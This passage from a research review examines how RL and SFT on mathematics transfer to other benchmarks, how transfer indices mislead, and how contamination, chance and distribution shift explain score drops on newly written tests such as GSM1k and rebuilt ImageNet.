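Suppose a model facing a planning problem uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and mathematics training eliminates B while keeping A and C in the same proportion. If only C works, the success rate rises from 20% to 29% (0.2/0.7). If only B works, it falls from 30% to zero. The same training can therefore help one model and harm another that initially uses different strategies.

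Their study of Qwen's solutions partly supports this account. On 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. About 13% of the RL-trained model's responses used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question, but 16 attempts are too few to show that these strategies were new.

### Training on technical documents

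Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, got a better result from knowledge-heavy training. They built about 100,000 questions from scientific and technical documents held by a US government office and used them to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each question came with a rubric, a list of 5 to 10 criteria worth different numbers of points. A judge model received the source passage and awarded points for each criterion, while the model in training received only the question. The reward was the share of available points earned, so an answer that earned 6 of 10 points scored 0.6 instead of failing.

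| Test | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Main | 25.22% | 33.93% | +8.71 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.24% | 32.32% | +8.08 |
| MATH | 50.06% | 52.88% | +2.82 |
| GSM8K | 84.53% | 85.44% | +0.91 |

This contrasts with Hu and colleagues' knowledge copy, which got worse on tests of its own kind. Partial credit may explain the difference, because a string match gives no reward to a mostly correct explanation. But the training questions and GPQA are both scientific, so the gain of about 8 points is closer to transfer within a subject than between subjects. The gains on mathematics, a different subject, were small, and the gain on GSM8K amounts to about 12 questions.

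The GPQA gains are also weaker evidence than two separate results, since the Diamond questions are a subset of the main set. Both scores started at about the 25% expected from guessing, so part of the gain may again come from formatting. Bhattarai and colleagues report a single training run and no comparison with a right-or-wrong reward on the same questions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the rubrics from that of the scientific material.

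## How the training method, its length and its data change transfer

SFT on worked solutions can raise mathematics scores almost as much as RL on the same problems, but it may affect other subjects quite differently. Chu and colleagues (2025) draw this contrast in "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that Chu and colleagues used synthetic tasks and did not train on long chains of thought. Studies that trained on long mathematics solutions have reached conflicting conclusions.

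### The same problems taught by SFT and by RL

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues compared RL and SFT directly by fine-tuning three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with RL and the other two with SFT on solutions generated by the larger Qwen3-32B. One SFT copy was trained on solutions from Qwen3-32B's "thinking" mode, which include long chains of thought, and the other on solutions from its non-thinking mode. The researchers discarded any Qwen3-32B solution with a wrong answer.

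| Kind of test | Test | Base | SFT, thinking | SFT, non-thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 52.0% | 16.0% | 55.7% |
| Mathematics | AIME 2025 | 9.3% | 37.0% | 13.0% | 38.0% |
| Mathematics | MATH500 | 60.4% | 85.0% | 77.2% | 87.8% |
| Mathematics | OlympiadBench | 27.9% | 25.0% | 22.7% | 33.8% |
| Other reasoning | GPQA Diamond | 42.6% | 55.9% | 48.7% | 57.7% |
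| Other reasoning | LiveCodeBench | 29.7% | 21.9% | 23.5% | 40.6% |
| Other reasoning | ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Other reasoning | HEAD-QA (healthcare) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 35.0% | 40.2% |
| Little reasoning | CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 5.3% | 28.2% |
| Little reasoning | MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 66.1% | 74.0% |
| Little reasoning | IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 41.4% | 70.0% |
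| Little reasoning | HaluEval (spotting false content) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 40.7% |

The RL copy improved on all 12 tests. The thinking SFT copy came close to it on AIME and MATH500 but scored below the base model on seven tests, including all four that need little reasoning.

The paper's table lists the RL copy's average on the other-reasoning tests as 60.0%, but its four scores average 51.0%. The 60.0% is probably a misprint, since the same table shows the RL copy only about 5 points ahead of the better SFT copy. The non-thinking copy's average should also be 44.1%, not 45.2%.

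The SFT copies scored 2.3% and 3.3% on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell factual content from false content. Guessing should get about half the questions right, so poor judgement alone can't explain these scores. The copies probably gave answers that the grader couldn't parse, perhaps because they wrote out their working when the format required a single word. That fault makes a model less useful, but it is not a loss of knowledge.

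### One planning test and the Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues summarise such results with the Transferability Index. For each test, they express the gain as a fraction of the base model's score:

relative gain = (score after − score before) / score before

They average the relative gains within each group of tests and then compare a group with mathematics:

index = 100 × average relative gain on the group / average relative gain on mathematics

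An index above zero means that the group improved along with mathematics. The highest value in the controlled experiment belongs to the non-thinking SFT copy, which scored +741.5 on other reasoning even though its LiveCodeBench and HEAD-QA scores fell. The relative gains explain how this happened:

- GPQA Diamond: +14%
- LiveCodeBench: −21%
- ACPBench: +548%
- HEAD-QA: −7%

These relative gains average about 134%, compared with 18% in mathematics, which gives an index of about 7.4 (134/18). Nearly all of the index comes from ACPBench, where the base model started at 10.7%. The next table applies the paper's formula to its published scores, first with all four tests and then without ACPBench. The last two columns were calculated for this report.

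| Copy | Index as printed | Recalculated | Without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, thinking | +68.6 | +85.7 | −0.5 |
| SFT, non-thinking | +741.5 | +741.5 | −24.9 |
| RL | +79.6 | +83.9 | +15.0 |

The base model's score of 10.7% on ACPBench before RL probably reflects unreadable answers. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained the same base model on the same problems and measured 54.3% before RL and 66.1% after it, and the two studies agree closely on the score after RL. The true gain in planning was therefore probably nearer 12 points than 55.

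The index has a similar weakness on the tests that need little reasoning. The RL copy's index falls from +29.3 to +4.6 without CoQA, where the base model also started at only 10%. The thinking SFT copy lost more on average than the non-thinking SFT copy (25 points, compared with 17), yet its index is better (−41.2, compared with −250.2). The non-thinking copy has the worse index because it improved less in mathematics, so the formula divides its losses by a smaller number.

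With ACPBench left out, the RL copy is still the only one with positive transfer to other reasoning tasks. So the experiment supports the claim that RL transferred better here, but the transfer was much smaller than the printed indices suggest.

### Published models and their starting points

Huan and colleagues also audited more than 20 reasoning models. Their detailed table gives the index for nine SFT models and six RL models. On tests that need little reasoning, the index is negative for all nine SFT models and positive for five of the six RL models. On tests of reasoning in other subjects, such as science and programming, it is positive for eight of the nine SFT models and all six RL models. Most of the SFT models therefore did transfer some of their mathematical improvement to other reasoning, at least by this measure.

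The gap between the SFT and RL models may also partly reflect their different starting points. Seven of the nine SFT models began as instruction-tuned models, which had already learned to follow requests, so their scores on a test like IFEval had further to fall. All six RL models began as pretrained models without instruction tuning, which left more room for improvement.

One pair of models avoids this problem because both started from Qwen3-14B-Base and used the same 232,000 questions on mathematics, chemistry, business and other subjects. On tests that need little reasoning, the SFT version's index was −56.6 and the RL version's was +38.9. This is better evidence than the comparison between groups that the method matters. At 32 billion parameters, however, the best SFT model and the only RL model were nearly equal, at −6.7 and −6.8.

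*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) breaks performance into separate skills and finds a similar pattern in models trained only on mathematics. After SFT, a few skills outside mathematics rose sharply and others fell below their starting level. After RL, the skill profile was more even, though gains outside mathematics were limited.

### How far each method moves the model

To look for an explanation, Huan and colleagues measured how much each method changes the model. They first used KL divergence, which compares two models' probabilities for the next token and is zero when those probabilities are identical. On MATH500, the divergence from the base model was 0.084 for the RL copy and 0.372 for the non-thinking SFT copy. On IFEval, which doesn't test mathematics, it was 0.019 and 0.283 respectively.

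They then checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token that a fine-tuned copy wrote. The average shift in rank was about 1 place for RL and 10.6 for non-thinking SFT. When the prompt asked for an email resigning from a job, only 14 tokens changed rank in the RL copy's response, compared with 158 in an SFT copy's. Many of those 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a long mathematical solution.

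This difference follows from RL being on-policy, meaning that the model trains on text it generates itself. Most of the tokens RL reinforces were already fairly likely, while a teacher's tokens may not have been. But the source of the text may not account for the whole difference, because the SFT learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was 50 times the RL one.

The third measurement fits the explanation less well. It reduces the network's internal activity on each test to two numbers per layer and calculates how far the average moved during training. In mathematics, the average moved 8.5 units for the RL copy and 19.2 for the thinking SFT copy. On tests that need little reasoning, it moved almost equally far for both, 36.9 and 38.2 units, yet the RL copy's mean score was 53.2% and the SFT copy's was 21.1%.

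The published models show the same mismatch. S1.1-32B, an SFT model, moved only 7.5 units on those tests but had an index of −36.8. The RL model in the matched pair moved 64.8 units and had an index of +38.9. SFT usually changes a model more, but the size of the internal change poorly predicts whether other abilities suffer.

The LessWrong post *Why Does Off-Model SFT Degrade Capabilities?* offers evidence that such losses need not be permanent. After SFT on another model's text, a student model became worse in only one of the two modes tested. If training had erased the ability, the student should have lost it in both. One of the post's hypotheses is that the student has to reason in an unfamiliar style, with phrases and steps it does not use well.

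### On-policy training without a reward

The latest version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, presented at ICML 2026, draws a different conclusion from the first. RL-trained models still transfer better than SFT-trained ones, but Huan and colleagues now identify on-policy training as the main cause. They report that it helps transfer whether the training signal comes from RL or supervised learning.

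Thinking Machines' comparison shows that ordinary RL and SFT differ both in whose text the model trains on and in how much feedback it gets, so comparing the two methods can't reveal which difference matters. Supervised training on the model's own text separates the two differences, because it keeps the text on-policy and removes the reward.

If on-policy text is enough for transfer, developers don't have to rely on problems with checkable answers. They could also have a stronger model grade what the student writes, which would extend the method to subjects where no program can check the answer.

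Training a model on text it generated itself (on-policy text) may preserve old abilities without always adding new ones. In the string-function experiment by Yuan and colleagues, a model that imitated its own correct solutions still failed on longer combinations of functions, while RL on the same problems helped. RL's advantage there came from the reward or from also learning from wrong answers.

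### When SFT continues for longer

Ren and colleagues suspected that researchers had been stopping SFT too early. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, the same base model Huan and colleagues used, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions by Qwen3-32B that all reached the correct answer. After one epoch (one pass through the data, or 80 updates to the weights), they saw much the same failure to transfer. Mathematics scores rose substantially, but programming and science scores rose little, and scores for following instructions and for open-ended chat fell.

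They then trained for eight epochs and tested the model along the way. Scores on programming, science, instruction following and chat typically fell at first, then rose above the base model's. Mathematics scores sometimes dipped too, but only briefly. A researcher who tested the model only during the dip would miss the later transfer and conclude that SFT had damaged the model.

Changes in response length suggest that the model learned to imitate long solutions before it learned to use the extra length productively. Early in training, its responses became much longer, but it kept following unproductive lines of reasoning. Responses then shortened as scores recovered. Later, its correct solutions contained more checking, and it reached higher accuracy with less text.

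The pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one setup, because similar results appeared with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, with different random settings, and in Granite-4.1-8B. Gemma3-27B's scores fluctuated more during training but also ended with substantial transfer. One exception was InternLM2.5-20B, which finished at 46.9% on IFEval, below its starting score of 51.1%.

Training on programming solutions raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics benchmark, from 14.7% to 60.3%, which is 89% of the gain from mathematics training. Mathematics training raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 37.5% to 55.1%, which is 60% of the gain from programming training. These shares are about as large as those in Mistral's RL experiments, so SFT can produce wide transfer between the two subjects.

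### More examples or more repetition

Training for eight epochs both adds updates and repeats examples. To separate the effects of the two, Ren and colleagues trained the same model in three ways, each with 640 updates.

| Training | Solutions processed | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| 20,480 examples, one epoch | about 20,000 | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
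| 2,500 examples, eight epochs | about 20,000 | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| 20,480 examples, eight epochs | about 164,000 | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |

The models in the two middle rows took about the same amount of compute to train, and eight passes over the small set did clearly better than one pass over the large one. On GPQA Diamond the difference was 13 points, or about 26 of the 198 questions. In this unusual case, seeing fewer problems led to better results on other subjects. This is compatible with *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, which reports that in most of its experiments one epoch did worse than two epochs on half as many examples.

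The last row shows that more examples still help when the model also sees each one eight times. The improvement could come from the greater variety of problems or from processing eight times as much text, since each update used eight times as many solutions.

Longer training can eventually lower scores, but doubling the number of epochs to 16 with the usual declining learning rate kept them stable or improved them. When Ren and colleagues also doubled the learning rate and held it constant, scores fell on most tests, including mathematics, and responses grew longer again. So a researcher can mistake the effects of too little or too much training for a limit of SFT itself, although too little training was the more common problem in this setup.

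A high score after SFT also doesn't reliably predict how well a later RL stage will go. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, which covers hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, found that starting RL from a model with higher scores after SFT could even produce a worse model than starting from the base model. Prediction error on unseen reasoning examples and pass@k at large k predicted the outcome of RL better. The pass@k result fits the earlier evidence, since RL needs occasional correct solutions to reinforce.

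### What the solutions need to contain

The content of the training solutions mattered as much as the length of training. Ren and colleagues compared four sets of about 20,000 examples, each with eight epochs:

- **Long solutions.** The mathematics problems and long chains of thought from the main experiment.
- **Short solutions.** The same problems and final explanations, with the exploratory thinking removed.
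- **Human solutions.** The same problems with solutions written by people, often short and with missing steps.
- **Countdown.** The game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, with long chains of thought by Qwen3-32B.

| Qwen3-14B trained on | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 77.8% | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
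| Long solutions | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Short solutions | 82.4% | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Human solutions | 74.8% | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown | 91.5% | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The Countdown result is the most direct evidence on whether fine-tuning draws out existing abilities. The game uses only the four basic arithmetic operations, and its solutions contain no geometry, programming or organic chemistry. Yet training on it produced just over half the AIME gain and nearly half the GPQA gain that came from training on real mathematics problems. The knowledge the model used on those tests must have come from earlier training. The model could instead learn from the game how to work through a problem, such as by trying an approach, checking it and going back after a mistake.

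Comparing the long and short solutions supports this reading. Both had the same problems and final explanations, so the exploratory thinking in the long solutions must account for most of the gains in mathematics, programming and science. On IFEval, however, training on the short solutions gave slightly better results. Training on the long solutions also made the models considerably more likely to comply with harmful requests.

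Ren and colleagues attribute the poor results from the human solutions to their quality, which is plausible, but those solutions also differ from the others in style. The short solutions came from a larger Qwen3 model, so they are probably closer to on-policy text, meaning text Qwen3-14B would write itself. InternLM, from another model family, also got worse on programming after training on the human solutions (from 17.6% to 3.9%) but not after training on the short ones (17.9%). Similarity between two Qwen models can't explain InternLM's results, though text by any language model may be easier for another to predict than text by people.

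### The strength of the base model

The benefit from Countdown depended heavily on the starting model. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than Qwen3-14B but much weaker in mathematics. Training on Countdown raised its MATH500 score from 53.7% to only 54.5%, while training on real mathematics problems with long solutions raised it to 80.3%. The way of working that a model learns from Countdown is of little use if the model doesn't know the mathematics it needs. This agrees with the controlled pretraining experiments, in which a skill transferred to a new setting only if the model had already learned the basics of that setting.

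Ren and colleagues also trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the same long mathematics solutions. The 14-billion-parameter model improved across subjects. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by a similar amount on MATH500, from 76.8% to 90.1%, but its gains transferred less to other subjects. It gained 2 points on LiveCodeBench, compared with 18 for the larger model, and 9 points on GPQA Diamond, compared with 19. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on every test, and its responses stayed long, apparently because it had copied the length of the solutions without learning to reason from them.

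The audit of published models is consistent with this. The S1.1 models share a training recipe and start from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The index on other reasoning tasks was −25 for the 7-billion-parameter model and +13 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

InternLM's result complicates the simple rule that stronger models transfer more. After training on long mathematics solutions, its GPQA score rose by 20.5 points, slightly more than Qwen3-14B's. But InternLM started at 20.9%, below the score expected from guessing, so some of the gain probably came from better formatting.

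### Why the two studies disagree

Huan et al. and Ren et al. used the same base model, learning rate and teacher for SFT on long solutions, and they share five tests besides MATH500. Comparing the scores shows where the results conflict. The one-epoch column gives scores for the version trained for 640 updates.

| Test | Huan: base → SFT | Ren: base → one epoch | Ren: base → eight epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
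| AIME 2024 | 13.0% → 52.0% | 14.7% → 48.0% | 14.7% → 66.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6% → 55.9% | 44.1% → 46.8% | 44.1% → 63.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7% → 21.9% | 37.5% → 45.4% | 37.5% → 55.1% |
| IFEval | 69.2% → 42.3% | 64.2% → 59.8% | 64.2% → 68.9% |
| HaluEval | 35.7% → 2.3% | 54.7% → 75.2% | 54.7% → 72.8% |

The studies agree that SFT helped on mathematics and science. Their results conflict on programming, instruction following and HaluEval, for more than one reason.

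Training length probably explains much of the difference in programming. Huan and colleagues trained for about 140 updates (1.5 epochs in large batches). Ren and colleagues saw little gain in programming after 80 updates and a large one after 640. Length also explains the direction of the IFEval result, since the score in Ren and colleagues' study was below the base model's after one epoch and above it after eight. But the score fell by 27 points in one study and 4 in the other, a difference too large to attribute confidently to training length alone.

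Training length can't explain the HaluEval results at all. One epoch was enough to raise the score by 20 points in the second study, whereas the score fell almost to zero in the first. The prompts or the grading must have differed enough to affect the scores, since even the untrained model scored 19 points higher on HaluEval and 17 points higher on MATH500 in the second study. Some of the damage that the first study attributes to SFT is therefore probably a mismatch between the model's answer style and the grader.

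None of this overturns the result for RL. The RL copy improved on all 12 tests after 140 training steps, with no sign at that point of the losses that SFT had caused. However, the comparison used the same problems for both methods without controlling the amount of training, so the RL copy may have trained on more solutions. It generated 16 solutions to each problem, so if each batch contained 512 problems, as the settings suggest, it learned from about 1.1 million solutions, while each SFT copy learned from about 70,000.

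Ren and colleagues compared SFT with RL, using the same base model, problems, batch size and number of updates. SFT scored higher on all five tests of mathematics, programming, science and knowledge, and the results for general abilities were mixed. They do not conclude that SFT is better, because the two methods used different amounts of compute and RL depends heavily on how researchers design the reward. SFT also used solutions from a larger model, while RL did not, so comparisons like this one measure the value of those solutions as well as the difference between the training methods.

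## Reading a lower score on a newly written test

Someone who tries a finished model on a new test usually sees only a lower score and doesn't have the earlier scores needed to measure transfer. If a model gets 90% on a well-known set of word problems and 80% on a set written last week, it may have memorised some of the old answers, or the new questions may be harder.

### Seven causes of a drop

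| Cause | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Harder questions | People also score lower on the new test, as do models that can't have seen the old one. |
| Contamination | The model can complete old questions from their opening words, but not new ones. |
| Repeated tuning to the old test | Newer models keep gaining on the old test but gain little on the new one. |
| Distribution shift | The drop disappears on new questions from the old source, and people do equally well on both sources. |
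| Missing knowledge | The drop shrinks when the prompt supplies the facts. |
| Answer-format failures | The responses contain correct answers that the grader missed, or stop before giving one. |
| Chance | The drop is within about two standard errors and shrinks when researchers add questions. |

Harder questions and questions that need unfamiliar facts are also distribution shifts in the broad sense. The table's separate row covers other changes, such as a new source or writing style.

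Repeated tuning can inflate a score even if nobody trains on the test questions. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them all on the same 100 questions. If their errors are independent, the best version will typically score about 87% by luck. If the developer publishes that version, its score will fall to about 80% on a new test.

### Odds and sampling error

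A stronger model's fall from 90% to 80% and a weaker model's fall from 50% to 40% are both 10 points, but the stronger model's fall is larger when measured by the odds of a correct answer. Its odds drop from 9 to 4, a ratio of 0.44, and its errors double. The weaker model's odds drop from 1 to 0.67, a ratio of 0.67, and its errors rise by only a fifth.

The role of chance depends on the number of questions. For a model with accuracy p on n independent questions, the standard error is

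√(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 points. At 80% the standard error is 4 points, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of 5 points (√(3² + 4²)). A 10-point drop is therefore only two standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in 20.

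Running a model several times on each question reduces the uncertainty in its score less than it seems to. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) collects four answers to every competition problem and counts each answer as a separate trial. For a model that scores 90% on 30 problems, this gives a standard error of 2.7 points. But a model that fails a problem once will often fail it again, so the four answers are not independent. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead treats the problem as the unit, because extra attempts don't add new problems. In the extreme case where the four answers to each problem are always all right or all wrong, the standard error is 5.5 points. The larger figure is safer for comparing two tests, since their problems differ.

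### Rebuilding ImageNet by its original recipe

The cleanest way to check an old test is to write a new one by the same procedure. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, after nearly ten years of competition on both. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, then paid online workers to pick out the ones that matched each label, using nearly the same instructions as the original team. They divided any drop into three parts:

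drop = (old score − accuracy on the old kind of image) + (accuracy on the old kind − accuracy on the new kind) + (accuracy on the new kind − new score)

Here "accuracy" means what the model would score on an unlimited supply of such images. The first part reflects tuning to the old test, the second reflects any difference between the two kinds of image, and the third reflects chance in the new sample. The new ImageNet test had 10,000 images, so chance could explain only about one percentage point.

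Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models stayed in almost the same order. On ImageNet, the new score was about 1.11 times the old score minus 20.2 points, so a model that scored 60% on the old test would lose 13.6 points and one that scored 80% would lose 11.4. The newest models lost the least. If tuning to the old test had caused the drops, they should have lost the most, because their developers had built on years of results from that test.

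How strongly this counts against tuning depends partly on the scale. The odds ratios below follow from the published accuracies.

| Model | Old test | New test | Drop in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.35 |
| Random features (an older method) on CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.46 |
| Best on ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.54 |
| AlexNet on ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.60 |

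Measured in odds, the best models lost slightly more than the others. Recht and colleagues prefer the probit scale, which converts each accuracy into a position on a bell curve, and on that scale the two CIFAR-10 models fell by the same amount (0.45). We should expect this if each image has a level of difficulty, each model has a level of skill, and the new images are harder by a fixed amount. The equal drop makes it unlikely that tuning grew much worse over the years, but as Recht and colleagues acknowledge, it can't exclude tuning that inflated every model's score equally.

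They also had direct evidence that small differences in difficulty mattered. About ten workers judged each image, and the share who accepted its label measured how clear it was. By this measure, the main test was about as clear as the original (73% compared with 71%), yet average accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower. When the researchers chose the clearest images from the same pool, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test.

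The models still did worse on the main test, even though it seemed to match the original in clarity. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to noise in the matching. Suppose workers accept clear images 90% of the time and ambiguous ones 50% of the time, and an image gets eight votes out of ten. The chance that it is clear is only about 52% if it comes from a pool that is 80% ambiguous, but about 95% if it comes from a finished test that is 80% clear. Matching the votes therefore lets more ambiguous images into the new test because they got high votes by chance.

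Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers, who accepted 85.2% of the original labels and 80.7% of the new ones. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. Anyone who matches a new reasoning test to an old one with a rough estimate of difficulty risks the same bias.

### The same recipe with different text

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, wrote four new versions of SQuAD, a test in which a model reads a passage and picks out the words that answer a question. They used the same procedure for all four, but drew one from Wikipedia, the original source, and three from other sources. They then tested more than 100 existing models. Scores are on the F1 scale, which runs up to 100 and gives partial credit for overlapping words.

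| Source of the new passages | Average drop for models | Drop for people |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The Wikipedia row shows almost no tuning, despite years of competition on SQuAD. The Reddit and Amazon rows show distribution shift, with drops of 14 and 17 points. A general rise in difficulty can't explain these drops, because the human readers, who were the researchers themselves, found these passages hardly more difficult than the new Wikipedia ones.

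Missing knowledge could also have explained the drop, because about a fifth of the Reddit and Amazon questions needed world knowledge to match differently worded phrases, compared with 8% in the original. But when Miller and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of reasoning and knowledge the questions required, this explained almost none of the drop. The ratings came from samples of 192 questions, so they could have missed a subtler difference. The style of the text probably caused the drop, though nobody identified which feature of it was responsible.

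### GSM1k

In 2024, many people suspected that language models had memorised GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) applied the rebuilding method to GSM8K. Human writers at the data company Scale AI produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without using language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write one that took the same number of steps to solve. The researchers then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers also matched those in GSM8K.

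Several checks tested whether the new problems matched the old ones. People asked to pick out the one new problem among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, though with so few people, that comparison could miss a modest difference in difficulty. Two older models trained on data from before GSM8K also did about equally well on both tests, but they were weak models, so their scores add little evidence. It is more reassuring that some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems.

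The largest drops were 8 points. For a model that scores around 80%, the standard error of the difference between the tests is about 1.6 points, so chance could explain a drop of 2 or 3 points but not one of 8. The pattern within model families is stronger evidence than any single drop. Almost every Phi and Mistral model did worse on GSM1k, whatever its size, while the strongest models of the time, including GPT, Gemini and Claude models, showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues also had people extract badly formatted answers from some of the models' responses, and the results barely changed.

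The paper tests for memorisation by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions. Models that assigned a higher probability tended to have larger drops in score on the new test, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would make the correlation 0.6, but the paper's analysis supports the lower figure.

Some models did not fit the pattern. The Llemma models assigned high probability to GSM8K's text, and their training data contained a few of its problems, yet their scores hardly dropped. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but did not assign the text an especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its reward model may have leaked correct chains of reasoning, and that other developers may have trained on very similar problems or chosen the model version that scored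 best on GSM8K.

Zhang and colleagues stress that an overfitted model can still reason. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, but it solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. Phi-2 could not have solved them by recalling memorised answers. The drop measures how much the GSM8K score overstated the model's ability, and most of Phi-2's score reflected ability.

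### Memorised questions in MATH500 and AIME

A more direct way to check for contamination is to give a model the first part of a question and see whether it can write the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with several mathematics tests in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. The table shows how often each model reproduced the last 40% of a question word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
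|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The pattern of success on older tests and failure on newer ones is hard to explain without contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH500 questions when given only the first 60% of each, compared with 2% on LiveMathBench.

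These figures are relevant to the pass@k experiments described earlier, many of which used Qwen2.5 models on MATH500, AMC and AIME 2024. A base model that has memorised a solution may produce it once in several hundred attempts, which would help it catch up with its RL-trained version. But Yue and colleagues found one of the base model's largest leads on Minerva, where the Qwen models that Wu and colleagues tested could complete only one of 272 questions. Contamination therefore probably does not fully explain the crossover.

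Wu and colleagues also reproduced a strange result from other groups, that RL improved Qwen's MATH500 score even with random rewards. The same training did not help Llama. Part of Qwen's gain came from adapting to the chat template, which had lowered its initial score. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers. This is plausible, but the arithmetic problems are also a different kind of problem from those in MATH500, and the researchers scored them by how close the answer was, so contamination is not the only difference between the two tests.

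Controlled pretraining avoids that difficulty. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With 10 copies or fewer, scores stayed near those of a model trained without the test set, but they jumped at around 100 copies. The largest model had only 344 million parameters and could solve almost no problems without memorising them, so these thresholds may not apply to models that can also reason.

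The same experiment shows how contamination can hide a transfer gain. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned the models on MATH's separate training questions. Models that had seen more than 10 copies of the test became worse at predicting its solutions. Yet on problems with changed numbers, prediction improved in 14 of 17 conditions. The models were learning something general while forgetting what they had memorised. A lower score on dataset B after training on A could have the same cause if B was in the pretraining data.

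Contamination can also enter during fine-tuning. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) reports that 53 of 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 overlap with the DAPO training set, which is popular for RL. Nearly all of the overlapping problems are from 2022 and 2023.

### Competitions held after training

A model can't have memorised a problem that nobody had published when its training ended. Whether a competition meets this condition depends on the model. *Seirênes* (2026) points out that AIME 2025 came after the release of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but before that of the 2507 versions of Qwen3, so it rules out memorisation only for the older model. AIME 2026 came after both releases.

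New competitions are not necessarily as hard as old ones, so Balunovic and colleagues used human contestants' scores to adjust for difficulty. If the same share of contestants reached 70% one year and 65% the next, a model's score should also fall by about 5 points. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than their AIME 2025 results predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less widely known competition run by Harvard and MIT students, which suggests that models had seen more of AIME 2024.

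Agreement among many models is weaker evidence here than it looks, because they were all tested on the same 30 problems. If the 2024 problems happened to be easier for language models relative to people, every model would appear contaminated. One model's AIME scores in the study of cross-model transfer show how much results can vary by year: 60.0% for 2022, 57.3% for 2023, 67.9% for 2024, 52.5% for 2025 and 56.7% for the first half of 2026. Comparing only 2024 with 2025 would show a fall of 15 points, but the standard error of the difference between scores on two such tests can be as large as 12 points.

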